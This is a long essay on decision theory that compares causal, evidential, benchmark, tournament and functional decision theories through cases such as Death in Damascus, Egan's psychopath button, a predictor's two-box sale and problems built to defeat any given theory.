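Richard Jeffrey proposed testing an act by the beliefs the agent would have if she were about to perform it. Write V(b | a) for the causal expected value of b, calculated with the probabilities she would have on learning that she will choose a:

V(b | a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(b in s)

Here s ranges over the states that her choice can't affect. An act a is ratifiable if V(a | a) is at least as great as V(b | a) for every alternative b. Neither choice is ratifiable, because V(Aleppo | Aleppo) is 10 while V(Damascus | Aleppo) is 990, and V(Damascus | Damascus) is 10 while V(Aleppo | Damascus) is 990.

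A ratifiable choice may not be the most profitable one. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* has an example in which you may take one of three boxes, which are red, green and transparent. A demon with great predictive powers has filled them as follows.

| | Predicted red | Predicted green | Predicted transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take red | £120 | £90 | £100 |
| Take green | £130 | £70 | £100 |
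| Take transparent | £100 | £100 | £100 |

If you start out thinking the three predictions are equally likely, red is worth £103.33 and the other two £100 each. As you settle on red, you become confident that the demon predicted it, and green starts to look £10 better. If you settle on green, both other boxes look better. Only the transparent box is ratifiable, because someone who is sure they will take it expects £100 in every box and has no reason to switch. An EDT agent takes the red box and probably gets £120, so insisting on a ratifiable choice would cost you £20.

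If CDT required acts to be ratifiable, it would forbid both cities in Death in Damascus, even though the man has to choose one. A looser rule permits every act whenever none is ratifiable. *Tournament Decision Theory* tests these rules on a version in which you would rather die among your friends in Aleppo than alone in Damascus, so being in Aleppo adds 100 whatever happens. If Death is practically infallible, Aleppo is worth 100 to an EDT agent and Damascus nothing. Choosing Aleppo seems clearly right, but neither choice is ratifiable, so the strict rule forbids both and the looser rule permits both.

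### The psychopath button

Andy Egan's best-known case, from 2007, makes the same asymmetry harder to dismiss. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he would much rather live with them than die. He is confident that only a psychopath would press the button, though pressing it would not make him one.

Suppose that a world without psychopaths is worth 10 to Paul, that his own death is worth −90, and that leaving things alone is worth 0. He thinks he is 95 per cent likely to be a psychopath if he presses and 5 per cent likely if he doesn't. At first he takes it for granted that he won't press, so his probability of being a psychopath is 0.05. CDT values pressing at:

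0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−90) = 9.5 − 4.5 = 5

That is better than 0, so a CDT agent who stops there presses the button. An EDT agent uses the probability that goes with pressing:

0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × (−90) = 0.5 − 85.5 = −85

She leaves the button alone, as most people think Paul should. But declining isn't ratifiable either, because if Paul is sure he won't press the button, he is also fairly sure he isn't a psychopath, which makes pressing it look safe.

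Several papers defend causal decision theory (CDT) against Egan's cases. In *Smokers and psychos*, Ahmed (2010) argues that if Newcomb's problem doesn't refute CDT, Egan's cases don't either. Whether Paul is a psychopath is as settled as the contents of the opaque box, so someone who ignores the evidence her choice provides in one case should ignore it in the other. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* also appeals to what causal theorists accept about Newcomb's problem. Bales (2020) argues that Egan's objection fails given a particular view of an agent's options and a popular account of intention.

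Ahmed's comparison is fair about the role of causation, but a two-boxer remains satisfied with her choice once she has made it, whereas Paul would want to take his back. *On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory* defends CDT by arguing that Egan and CDT evaluate the act under inconsistent descriptions of the situation, so the case is no counterexample. Even so, it accepts that CDT can recommend acts that look wrong as soon as the agent decides on them. If deciding means forming an intention, such an agent has trouble keeping any intention long enough to act on it.

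### Deliberating to an equilibrium

Frank Arntzenius and Joyce replied that Paul hasn't finished thinking. On their view, a CDT agent should calculate, lean a little towards the better act, revise her probabilities to reflect that leaning, and calculate again. She stops when further calculation gives her no reason to lean differently.

If x is Paul's probability that he will press, his probability that he is a psychopath is 0.05 + 0.9x. Pressing and declining have equal value when that second probability is 0.1, so when x is 1/18, or about 5.6 per cent. Pressing looks better below this point and declining looks better above it, so his deliberation settles there. In Death in Damascus the agent ends up evenly divided between the cities. In the three-box problem, starting from equal probabilities, she ends with a probability of 2/3 for red and 1/3 for green, where both look worth £110.

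This removes the dependence on where the agent happened to start, and it gives the theory an outcome when no act is ratifiable. It is less clear that this outcome gives advice. Paul wanted to know whether to press the button, and the theory gives him a probability that he will. Joyce can reply, following David Velleman, that a decision is a kind of self-fulfilling belief about what one will do, but then even a simple choice about a button depends on a substantial theory of the mind. Both acts also have the same causal value at the equilibrium, so the calculation does not rule out pressing, although Paul will very probably die if he presses.

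The equilibrium also gives a strange answer when you prefer Aleppo. If Death is practically infallible, the two cities tie when Death is 55 per cent likely to be in Aleppo, so you should end up 55 per cent confident of going there. That is only five points from an even split, even though your preference seemed to settle the matter.

Tossing a coin is different from being evenly divided between two options. Ahmed imagined that Death can predict people but not a magic coin, which you can use for a small fee of, say, 1 unit of utility. Heads sends you to Aleppo and tails to Damascus. Wherever Death is, the coin gives you an even chance of escaping him. If survival is worth 1,000 and death 0, the expected utility of using the coin is 0.5 × 1,000 − 1 = 499. An EDT agent buys it because choosing either city without it means almost certain death.

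A CDT agent never buys the coin, which is worth 499. The values of the two cities, 1,000d and 1,000(1 − d), always add up to 1,000, so one of them is at least 500. Deliberating to an equilibrium doesn't help, because at 50–50 each city is worth 500. The agent keeps her fee and goes to a city that Death has probably predicted. If the coin were free, it would tie with the two cities at 50–50 and would be ratifiable, but CDT would still give her no positive reason to toss it.

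### Two boxes for sale

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case that, unlike a meeting with Death in a market, someone would have a reason to set up. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may take one of them or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Both think her predictions are 75 per cent accurate, and the buyer has no way of randomising that the seller can't predict.

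Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be the buyer's probabilities that she predicted the first box, the second box and no purchase. The first box contains money if she predicted either of the other two options, and likewise for the second:

P(money in box 1) = p₀ + p₂

P(money in box 2) = p₀ + p₁

The two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, since p₀ + p₁ + p₂ = 1. So at least one of them is 1/2 or more, whatever the buyer believes about the prediction. Under CDT, the expected gain from buying that box is at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so the buyer pays.

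She correctly predicts which box he will pick 75 per cent of the time, and when she does, that box is empty. It contains $3 the other 25 per cent of the time, so his average return is 0.25 × $3 − $1, a loss of $0.25. He knows this as soon as he has paid, because he then treats his own purchase as evidence like any other. An EDT agent does the same calculation before paying, so she does not buy a box.

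In Newcomb's problem, Joyce could say that two-boxers are poor because the predictor gave them poor options. That explanation doesn't apply here, because every buyer could have declined to buy and lost nothing.

Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the expected loss into a certain one. On Monday, after the prediction but before the sale, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. She doesn't try to predict whether the buyer will accept. He can't commit himself in advance, and he knows he will buy a box on Tuesday. On Monday he treats that purchase as an event to forecast and expects to lose $0.25 on it, so he pays $0.20 to avoid it. He could have kept all his money by refusing on both days. An EDT agent who knew that she would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay on Monday, so the trouble comes from what CDT recommends on Tuesday.

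### Replies to the sale

The seller can profit with less than 75 per cent accuracy, which weakens the most complete defence, that nobody can predict a CDT agent well enough. If she is right 60 per cent of the time, she can put $2.25 in the boxes instead of $3. The CDT buyer still expects to gain at least 12.5 cents but loses 10 cents on average. A suitable sum exists for any accuracy above 50 per cent. People are predictable enough for this even when being predictable puts them at a disadvantage. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online program for playing rock-paper-scissors that had won 61 per cent more often than it had lost over about 2.2 million rounds. A deterministic computer program is even easier to predict, since anyone with a copy of its code can run it to see what it will do.

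Even if the buyer can toss a coin, CDT never strictly prefers tossing it, so a CDT buyer who breaks ties alphabetically remains predictable. If a buyer does randomise, the seller can announce that she will empty both boxes whenever she sees him toss a coin. Randomising then causes a loss, so he goes back to choosing a box directly. Her seeing him randomise in his head is hardly more far-fetched than her predicting his choice.

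Requiring a ratifiable choice doesn't solve the problem either. If the buyer expects to buy one box, the other looks better. If he expects to buy nothing, both boxes are probably full and he should buy one. Tossing an unpredictable coin to choose between the boxes would be ratifiable, but if the seller leaves both boxes empty whenever she predicts that he will toss it, no option is ratifiable.

Another reply is that CDT was never meant for such cases, so testing it on them is unfair. Oesterheld and Conitzer admit they have little to say to someone who believes this, but they point out that the sale closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which causal theorists use to promote CDT, and that we would still want some theory for predictable agents.

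One could instead accept the loss. Agents who follow EDT also abandon their earlier plans in some cases, for example when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, so causal theorists can fairly object to a double standard. But in those cases something happens between the plan and the act that explains the change of mind, such as the predictor finishing her examination or the agent seeing the money. Nothing like that happens between Monday and Tuesday. Many people also accept expected utility because those who violate it can be led into certain losses, and it would be odd for them to dismiss a certain loss when a CDT agent suffers it.

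A causal theorist might instead have the agent follow on Tuesday whatever plan she would have committed to on Monday. This saves the $0.20 but doesn't help with the original sale, which involves only one decision. It also makes the theory sensitive to trivial details. Suppose that on Thursday someone decides whether to eat a peppermint, on Friday a predictor scans her brain, and on Saturday she faces Newcomb's problem. If she follows the plan that CDT would have favoured at her first decision, she takes one box. If she had not faced the peppermint decision, her first decision would have come after the scan, and she would take both boxes.

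The best repair that Oesterheld and Conitzer consider drops the assumption that the buyer has a single probability for each box. Suppose he takes seriously one set of probabilities on which the first box is 75 per cent likely to be empty and another on which the second is. If he judges each act by the set that gives it the lowest expected value, buying either box is worth −$0.25 and buying nothing is worth $0, so he declines. He still takes both of Newcomb's boxes, because doing so pays $1,000 more than taking one under every set of probabilities. The repair keeps CDT's most distinctive verdict, but the agent no longer maximises ordinary expected utility.

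The sale bears on whether a procedure that can break eventually will. Newcomb problems are rare in ordinary life, but anyone who can predict a CDT agent slightly better than chance can make money by offering to sell the agent boxes. Keeping track of the results won't teach the agent to stop buying, because the agent already knows that people who buy a box lose a quarter on average.

### Future selves as voters

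R. A. Briggs, in the 2010 paper *‘Decision-theoretic paradoxes as voting paradoxes’*, argues that this succession of failures is no accident. Each act open to an agent would leave her with slightly different beliefs. Whether she chooses Aleppo or Damascus, she will then think Death is in the city she chose. We can treat her possible future selves as voters who rank the acts, and a decision theory as a rule for combining their votes. Unlike in an ordinary election, each act supplies both a candidate and a voter.

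EDT scores each act a by V(a | a), the value that the self who chose it assigns to it. CDT averages the values that all the selves assign to the act, weighting each by how likely the agent thinks she is to become that self. Ralph Wedgwood's benchmark theory compares an act with its rivals from the point of view of the self who chose it. On the simplest version, the score of a is V(a | a) minus the average of V(b | a) over all the available acts b.

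Benchmark theory handles several of the earlier cases well. In Newcomb's problem with a near-perfect predictor, one-boxing falls $500 short of its benchmark and two-boxing beats its own by $500, so the agent takes both boxes. Paul does not press the button, since pressing falls 42.5 short and declining only 2.5. But *Tournament Decision Theory* describes a version of Death in Damascus in which benchmark theory fails badly. In this version, you can also go to Babylon, where Death's relatives are holding a reunion.

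| | Predicted Aleppo | Predicted Damascus | Predicted Babylon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 100 | 1,100 | −1 |
| Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | −1 |
| Babylon | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Going to Babylon is never better than going elsewhere and may be much worse. Yet benchmark theory recommends Babylon, because Aleppo falls about 266 short of its benchmark and Damascus about 366, while Babylon meets its own exactly, since Death will find you anywhere if he has predicted Babylon. Wedgwood would exclude such options before calculating, on the ground that they don't deserve to be taken seriously. Briggs responds by making Babylon very slightly better than the other cities in the last column. Babylon is then no longer worse across the board, so it can't be excluded on that ground, and benchmark theory still recommends it.

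Briggs proves that no rule for scoring acts can satisfy two conditions at once. As *Tournament Decision Theory* restates them, with O(a) for the overall score of an act, they are:

- **Pareto:** O(a) > O(b) whenever V(a | x) ≥ V(b | x) for every act x, with V(a | x) > V(b | x) for at least one.
- **Self-sovereignty:** Take two decision problems with values V and V′ and overall scores O and O′. If V(x | a) = V′(x | a) and V(x | b) = V′(x | b) for every act x, then O(a) > O(b) exactly when O′(a) > O′(b).

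Pareto means that one act beats another if some selves prefer it and none disagree. Self-sovereignty means that whether a ranks above b depends only on the preferences of the self who chose a and the self who chose b. The idea is that someone choosing between Aleppo and Damascus has no reason to consult the self who went to Babylon.

A small example is enough to show the conflict. Suppose a nearly perfect predictor has arranged these payoffs for three acts.

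| | Values of the self who chose A | Values of the self who chose B | Values of the self who chose C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The selves who chose A and B both prefer A to B, and only the self who chose C disagrees. In a second problem, the first two columns are the same, but the self who chose C also prefers A to B. All three selves now prefer A, so A ranks above B by Pareto. Under self-sovereignty, only the values of the selves who chose A and B affect how those two options are ranked. Those values are the same in both problems, so A ranks above B in the original problem too.

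The same argument works for the other pairs. The selves who chose B and C both prefer B to C, so B must rank above C. The selves who chose C and A both prefer C to A, so C must rank above A. That gives A above B, B above C, and C above A, which no set of scores can satisfy.

EDT and benchmark theory obey self-sovereignty, because each scores an act using only the values of the self who chose it. Both can violate Pareto. EDT does so in Newcomb's problem, where both selves think that taking the second box adds $1,000, and benchmark theory does so when it recommends going to Babylon. CDT obeys Pareto as long as the agent gives every act some probability, but it violates self-sovereignty because it weights the values of all the selves by how likely the agent thinks each one is.

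### How much the theorem rules out

Most decisions don't produce this kind of disagreement. If choosing an act tells the agent nothing new about the states her acts can't affect, all her future selves agree on the value V(a) of each act a. EDT's score for a is then V(a), CDT's is an average of identical values and so also V(a), and benchmark theory's is V(a) minus an amount that is the same for every act, so all three rank the acts identically. Briggs argues that a wide range of situations meet this condition, using the tickle defence, on which an agent who knows her own mind gets no further evidence from her choice.

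A LessWrong reader discussing *‘Decision-theoretic paradoxes as voting paradoxes’* wondered whether the result would still hold with more information. Kenneth Arrow's theorem, that no voting rule meets a short list of reasonable conditions, applies when voters only rank the candidates. If voters can also say how strongly they prefer one candidate to another, we can add up their scores and avoid Arrow's conclusion.

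This doesn't work against Briggs. The argument above already uses numbers, and it keeps the numbers of the two relevant selves the same from one problem to the next. Adding up everyone's scores satisfies Pareto, but it gives the third self a say, which self-sovereignty forbids. *Tournament Decision Theory* has another case that shows what may follow if we drop self-sovereignty. In the version where you prefer Aleppo, the total is 1,200 for Aleppo and 1,000 for Damascus. Suppose you can also go to Babylon to be tortured and killed by Death's brother, which is worth −500 whatever Death predicted. If Death predicts that you will go there, he takes a holiday in Aleppo. This adds a voter who values Damascus at 1,000 and Aleppo at 100, so Damascus now wins by 2,000 to 1,300, although the only change is an extra option that nobody would choose.

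Another reader complained that the theorem doesn't distinguish CDT from an "evil" CDT that always picks the worst act. That is true, but the theorem only rules out any scoring rule with both properties. It doesn't establish which rule comes closest to being adequate.

*Tournament Decision Theory* avoids the theorem by giving up overall scores. It compares acts two at a time, from both of the relevant points of view, like teams that play each other home and away. Act a beats b if:

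[V(a | a) − V(b | a)] + [V(a | b) − V(b | b)] > 0

The permissible acts are those in the smallest group whose members all beat every act outside it. This is one of several possible rules, and the paper uses it mainly as an illustration. An agent who follows the theory takes both of Newcomb's boxes, does not press Paul's button, buys the magic coin and never goes to Babylon. In the example with A, B and C, each act beats one rival and loses to the other, so the theory permits all three.

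That is a better record than CDT's, but the theory still fails in the two-box sale. Someone who has chosen the first box thinks it was worth $0.25 less than declining. Someone who has declined thinks the box is at least 75 per cent likely to be full, which makes it worth at least $1.25 more than declining. Taken together, these comparisons favour buying by at least $1, and the same is true of the second box, so the theory doesn't permit declining. Benchmark theory also recommends buying. If the seller's mistakes are split equally between the other two options, a box falls about 71 cents short of its benchmark and declining falls about $1.08 short. Both theories correct CDT's treatment of Death and keep its advice about Newcomb's problem, but a moderately good predictor can still make money from their followers.

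### Scoring, supposing and planning

The theories so far differ mainly over what an agent should suppose when she considers an act. A complete theory must also specify how to score a gamble once its probabilities are known, and how today's plan should constrain tomorrow's choice. Several theorems connect these three questions, so they can't be answered separately.

Whether randomising helps also depends on how the agent scores gambles. In the version where you prefer Aleppo, if Death is 55 per cent likely to be there whatever you do, each city has an expected utility of 550. A free, unpredictable coin weighted 55 to 45 in favour of Aleppo also has an expected utility of 550, because the expected utility of a mixture is the average of what it mixes. Lara Buchak's theory of risk instead starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each improvement, multiplied by a function of the chance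 of doing at least that well. If that function squares the chance, Aleppo is worth 100 + 1,000 × 0.45², which is 302.5, and Damascus is worth 1,000 × 0.55², also 302.5. The coin is worth only about 290, so a cautious agent like this would rather go straight to one of the cities than toss it.

Requirements on how an agent plans can also restrict how she scores options. Peter Hammond proved in 1988 that if an agent treats the same remaining choices alike wherever they occur in any finite decision tree, and small changes in probability never make her preferences jump, she must act as if maximising expected utility at each point where she has information. Treating the same remaining choices alike is a much stronger requirement than learning something and choosing again, and theorists who reject expected utility usually reject it.

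They then have to deal with changes of mind. Suppose someone switches to the gamble in Allais's ticket example, but would rather have $2,400 for certain than a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500. She holds the bet that pays $2,400 on tickets 1 to 34, and pays $1 to swap it for the one that pays $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34. She then learns whether her ticket is above 34. If it isn't, she pays another $1 to swap back. Whatever ticket she draws, she ends up $1 or $2 poorer than if she had kept her original bet. Johan Gustafsson has constructed a money pump of this kind that, given some further assumptions, works even on an agent who foresees her later choices.

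She can avoid the loss without adopting expected utility. If she compares whole plans at the start, any sensible rule will rank "swap, then swap back" below "keep the bet", because keeping it pays more on every ticket. But she then has to carry out the plan she picked. If she plans to swap and not swap back, she must turn down the certain $2,400 when she learns her ticket is below 35, even though she would prefer it by then. For the same reason, a CDT agent in the two-box sale avoids paying to cancel if it chooses a whole plan on Monday.

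All three questions affect whether it can be rational to avoid free information. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent who maximises expected utility never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before she chooses. He assumed that she updates in the standard way, that looking doesn't change the payoffs or remove any options, and that her acts are not evidence about the states. Peter Wakker showed in 1988 that agents who violate Independence can prefer not to look. Changing what the agent supposes can have the same effect. In an exercise in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Newcomb's predictor threatens to reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays £100,000. If the predictor is 95 per cent accurate, an EDT agent who keeps the box closed expects £950,000 from taking it alone. She knows that if she sees inside she will take both boxes, and she expects only £51,000 from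 doing so, so she pays not to be told. A CDT agent would take both boxes either way, so she sees no reason to pay.

The repair that worked best against the two-box sale, judging each act by the least favourable probabilities, has a similar drawback. Someone who applies this rule afresh whenever she learns something may abandon a plan that the same rule recommended earlier. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed that she can avoid this by restricting which sets of probabilities she starts with. Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff let her start with any set, but how she updates it must then depend on the choice she was facing. A causal theorist who uses the worst-case rule to turn down the seller's boxes has to accept one of these restrictions, commit to her earlier plans, or accept that she may abandon them.

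## A losing problem that can be built for any decision theory

CDT agents lose money in the two-box sale, as do followers of two theories meant to improve on CDT, but an EDT agent avoids the loss by declining to buy. Skalse argues that no theory, including those nobody has thought of yet, can avoid every trap of this kind, because anyone who knows what a theory permits can build a problem in which its followers do worse than somebody else.

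### The organiser's boxes

Let X be any decision theory that always permits at least one act. An organiser puts two boxes in front of someone, who may take either one but not both. The transparent box holds $1,000. The organiser works out whether X permits taking the opaque box in this situation. If it does, she leaves that box empty. If not, she puts $2,000 in it. The person choosing knows all this.

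| What X permits | Opaque box holds | A follower of X gets | A rival theory recommends | A follower of the rival gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | The opaque box | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | $0 | $0 | The transparent box | $1,000 |
| Either box | $0 | $1,000 or $0 | The transparent box | $1,000 |

When X permits only one box, the rival recommends the other, and the rival's follower ends up $1,000 ahead. When X permits either box, the rival's follower never does worse, and does better whenever X's follower takes the opaque box. For example, if X tells its followers to toss a fair coin, they average $500.

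A follower of X who happens to take the transparent box in the last row does as well as anyone. But she can't thank X for that, since X would equally have let her leave with nothing. (Skalse's own remark on this case puts $2,000 in the opaque box, which contradicts the set-up, but the point survives if the lucky choice is the transparent box.)

When the boxes are built for EDT, an agent who knows that she follows EDT treats taking the opaque box as evidence that EDT permits taking it, and therefore that the box is empty. She takes the transparent box and gets $1,000. When the boxes are built for FDT, an FDT agent supposes that her algorithm outputs "opaque" and sees that the organiser would then have left that box empty, so she also takes the transparent box and gets $1,000. A CDT agent facing either set of boxes can work out that the opaque box contains $2,000, so she takes it.

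A CDT agent facing the boxes built for CDT is in much the same position as the man in Damascus. If she is sure that CDT permits only one of the boxes, the other looks better by $1,000, because the opaque box is full if CDT permits only the transparent one and empty if CDT permits only the opaque one. However a causal theorist resolves this, CDT either falls under one of the table's rows or gives no verdict.

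### Patches and switches

Suppose someone adds a clause to X that requires its followers to take the better box in the problem built for X. Followers of the new theory, X+, do well in that problem because the organiser is still consulting X. But she can set up new boxes and consult X+ instead, and the same table then applies to X+.

A broader clause doesn't help either. It might tell people to take the transparent box whenever an organiser has consulted their theory. They would then get $1,000 every time, while other people took the $2,000. No theory can earn its followers more than $1,000 in its own version of the problem, because the $2,000 is there only if the theory forbids taking it.

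One could also propose a higher-level theory, on which people should follow whichever decision theory does best in the problem at hand. This theory still permits some box, so the organiser can consult it like any other. Followers of X can't escape by switching to a better theory when they see the boxes, either. If X permits the switch, it in effect permits the box they would take afterwards, and the organiser takes this into account. Someone who gives up X for reasons unrelated to X can get the $2,000. But a fixed rule for revising one's decision procedure is part of that procedure, so the organiser can study it too.

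If X gives different advice to people with different beliefs, the organiser works out what it permits for someone with the follower's beliefs. Randomising doesn't defeat her either. With ten boxes, she works out how likely a follower of X is to take each one and puts $1,000,000 in the least likely, or in the lowest-numbered of these if there is a tie. That box has at most a 10 per cent chance of being taken, so a follower of X wins at most one time in ten. If the follower picks completely at random, all ten boxes tie and the money is in box 1, where anyone who doesn't follow X can work out that it is and take it.

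### Whether the problem makes sense

The set-up looks circular, because the organiser has to work out what X permits in a situation that depends on what X permits. If she did this by simulating a follower of X who was simulating her, neither would finish.

Logicians have a way to avoid this. *A primer on provability logic* lists posts from 2014 and 2015 on "evil" decision problems and on a sense in which UDT is optimal. The agents in this work look for proofs about what would follow from each act instead of simulating their surroundings, and a theorem about self-referential formulas guarantees exactly one answer to what each agent does. For every decision theory of this kind, there is a problem in which it gets the second-best outcome while a simple rival gets the best.

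The optimality result is that for each provably fair problem, some version of UDT gets the best outcome any agent could get, provided that it can use a few extra true axioms in its proofs. But no single version does best on all of these problems.

One might object that the rival isn't wiser than X and wins only because it has had time to complete a calculation about X that X can't complete about itself. A more lenient test would be to tell the follower of X what the rival chose. With the original boxes, she could then do as well by copying the rival. But the organiser can instead fill the opaque box according to what X permits someone who has been told the rival's choice, and then the table applies to her again.

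### Three replies and what they do to Newcomb's problem

Skalse considers whether the problem is unfair. Anyone can win by taking the better box. The organiser doesn't need to know which theory the chooser follows, and two people who take the same box get the same amount. In these respects the problem is easier to defend than Newcomb's. Joyce's reply about different options doesn't apply, because everyone finds the same contents in the boxes. The organiser also doesn't have to predict anyone's choice, only to work out what X permits, which must be possible if anyone can follow X.

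Ruling out the problem therefore requires a principle, and a strict one would also rule out Newcomb's problem. For instance, if payoffs could never depend on the output of a decision algorithm, one-boxers would lose their best-known argument against CDT. A narrower principle might distinguish Newcomb's predictor, who treats each person according to that person's own choice, from the organiser, who treats everyone according to what X permits. That would keep Newcomb's problem, but the principle would need a justification other than that it protects X from this problem.

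Another reply is that followers of X and of its rival don't face the same problem, because they know different things. Skalse distinguishes three ways two people's situations can be equivalent. They are physically equivalent if they have the same possible states and acts, with the same consequences and utilities. They are experientially equivalent if the two people observe the same things before choosing. They are epistemically equivalent if the two people agree on the probability of every proposition.

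Suppose X permits only the transparent box. A follower of X who knows that she follows it thinks the opaque box will be empty if she takes it. A follower of the rival theory is certain that it is full whatever she does. Their situations are physically and experientially equivalent, but not epistemically, because they have different beliefs about the box. If two agents face the same problem only when their situations are equivalent in all three ways, X hasn't lost to anyone.

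This reply would also rule out some comparisons in Newcomb's problem. EDT and CDT agents who know their own theories can predict their choices and so infer what is in the opaque box. They therefore have different beliefs when they choose, so they would not be facing the same problem, and the "why ain'cha rich?" argument would not apply. If they couldn't predict their choices, the argument might apply again. It is strange for the test of a theory to depend on how well its followers know themselves. The reply also protects EDT in the smoking lesion. An EDT agent who expects to refrain assigns a lower probability to having the lesion than a CDT agent who expects to smoke does, so her lost pleasure would no longer count against EDT.

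Someone might instead accept that X's followers earn less but insist that X is right anyway. Skalse finds it reasonable to argue that X is right to permit only the transparent box, because its followers then get $1,000 and would get nothing if it permitted only the opaque one. But unless the rival's follower is making a mistake, the right choice then depends on which theory a person already follows. Skalse suspects that this amounts to saying that the two people face different problems.

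Two-boxers already say that CDT is right although its followers end up poorer, but they can't use this argument. The argument depends on what a theory's followers would get if the theory gave different advice, and in Newcomb's problem that test favours one-boxing. The argument suits FDT better, since FDT agents reason in much the same way. But someone who defends FDT by saying that it can be right while earning less should be careful about attacking CDT for earning less.

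### A rock that names $9

The symmetrical ultimatum game replaces the organiser with a second player. Each player names a whole number of dollars, at least $1. If the two amounts add up to $10 or less, both players get what they named. Otherwise, both get nothing.

Suppose a follower of X is playing against a rock with "$9" painted on it. The rock's number can't change, so the best she can do is name $1, and the rock gets $9. Now replace the rock with a second follower of X. The two players are alike, so they get the same amount on average, and since they have at most $10 to share, that average can't be more than $5. Against the same opponent, the rock therefore gets at least $4 more than a follower of X does on average.

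X could avoid this by recommending that its followers sometimes name more than $1 against the rock. But then they would sometimes get nothing, and they would do worse against it than someone who always names $1. So whatever X recommends, its followers do worse than people using some other strategy, either against the rock or against each other.

Critics say the game is unfair because the opponent responds to more than the number named. Suppose you hear about the rock's success and resolve to name $9 no matter what. A follower of X who recognises this strategy has good reason to refuse you, because giving in would encourage others to try it. You then get nothing for naming the same number that got the rock $9.

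An engineer couldn't exploit the trick by building a rock either, if the opponent understood what she was doing. The opponent would arguably be playing against her, not the rock, and could accept such a demand slightly less than five times in nine. The rock would then get slightly less than $5 on average, so building it would gain her nothing over splitting the money evenly.

Defenders of the example answer that playing against someone who thinks as you do is ordinary. If a game becomes unfair as soon as a follower of X plays it, then doing best in fair games is only a weak point in X's favour.

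The critics are right about the definition, because the payoffs depend on how a player came to name $9, but the defenders are right that the game can still matter, especially for a theory that many agents are supposed to follow. The organiser's boxes are the better counterexample, because she would pay the same amount for the opaque box whether it was selected by reasoning or by accident.

### Failing by one's own standard

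All these examples compare a theory with a rival. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, proves a related result that needs no rival, because the standard is the agent's own. Hoang divides the agent into an epistemic system, which forms beliefs, and a decision system, which picks the act. An act a is optimal if the epistemic system expects at least as much reward from it as from any alternative b:

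E(reward | a) ≥ E(reward | b)

The epistemic system must assign every act a nonzero probability, since otherwise these expectations would be undefined. The theorem is that for any n, there is a problem with n options in which every such agent assigns a probability of at least 1 − 1/n to choosing badly. With ten options, that probability is at least 90 per cent.

The proof uses n closed boxes and one prize. The agent is convinced that a predictor has all her data and shares her starting beliefs, so he can calculate how likely she thinks she is to take each box. He puts the prize in the lowest-numbered box to which she gives a chance of 1/n or less. At least one box must meet this condition, because the chances add up to 1. Suppose the chances for three boxes are 50, 30 and 20 per cent. The prize is in the second box, since 30 per cent is less than a third. The agent can work this out too,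 using her epistemic system, so she knows that the other two boxes are bad choices and that she is 70 per cent likely to take one of them.

Taking the second box seems right only as long as her epistemic system doesn't predict it. If it did, the chance would rise above a third and the prize would be somewhere else. No beliefs about her own choice would let her expect to choose well. The theorem limits what she can expect of herself, but she might still find the prize.

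Hoang concludes that a choice can be optimal in this sense, but that no algorithm can guarantee that its choices will be. A designer can hope at most for an algorithm whose choices are often optimal. Hoang compares this to the no-free-lunch theorems about learning and leaves open what else we should require of a good decision algorithm.

The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2001. In AIXI's framework, the reward for an act can't depend on how confident the agent was that it would choose that act. This is a severe kind of fairness restriction, because it also excludes a Newcomb predictor who examines how the agent makes decisions. Hoang notes that the restriction seems unrealistic for any agent that is part of the world it acts in, since something else in that world could study the agent.

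A second theorem by Hoang gives a measure of the self-knowledge that matters in Newcomb's problem. Let p be the probability that the agent will take one box, according to her epistemic system. The predictor starts with the same prior beliefs, has all her data and perhaps more, and arrives at his own probability. He then fills the opaque box with exactly that probability. Let σ² be the variance of his probability as she sees it, which is a measure of how much more she expects him to know. With the usual prizes, one-boxing is at least as good by her own standard if and only if:

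σ² / (p(1 − p)) ≥ 0.001

If the predictor knows nothing that she doesn't, σ² is zero and two-boxing is better. If she thinks she is equally likely to do either, one-boxing is better once the standard deviation of his forecast exceeds about 1.6 percentage points, so he needs to know only slightly more than she does about what she will choose.

### Where to draw the line around fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory can outperform all others in every problem, since a mind reader could pay only the followers of a rival theory, or only people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They restrict their claim for FDT to fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the dilemma at hand. They think some theory may match or beat every rival in fair problems, if someone can make fairness precise.

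The words "in the dilemma at hand" exclude an easy argument from *How can we compare decision theories?*, an early forum post. Any two different theories must disagree in some situation. A predictor could simulate you in that situation and then offer you two envelopes. The right one holds $1,000, and the left one holds $1,000,000 if you did what the second theory recommends in the simulation, and nothing otherwise. Followers of the first theory can't get more than $1,000. A commenter replied that the loss comes from ignorance rather than a bad theory, because the simulated agent didn't know what her choice would be used for and would have taken it into account if she had.

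The organiser's boxes are harder to exclude, because the person choosing knows everything relevant and only her present choice counts. An argument Yudkowsky and Soares use to defend Newcomb's problem also seems to apply here. They say that people may not control which decision procedure they use but do control their actions, and that anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box. Similarly, when X permits only the transparent box, a follower of X could get the $2,000 by taking the opaque one.

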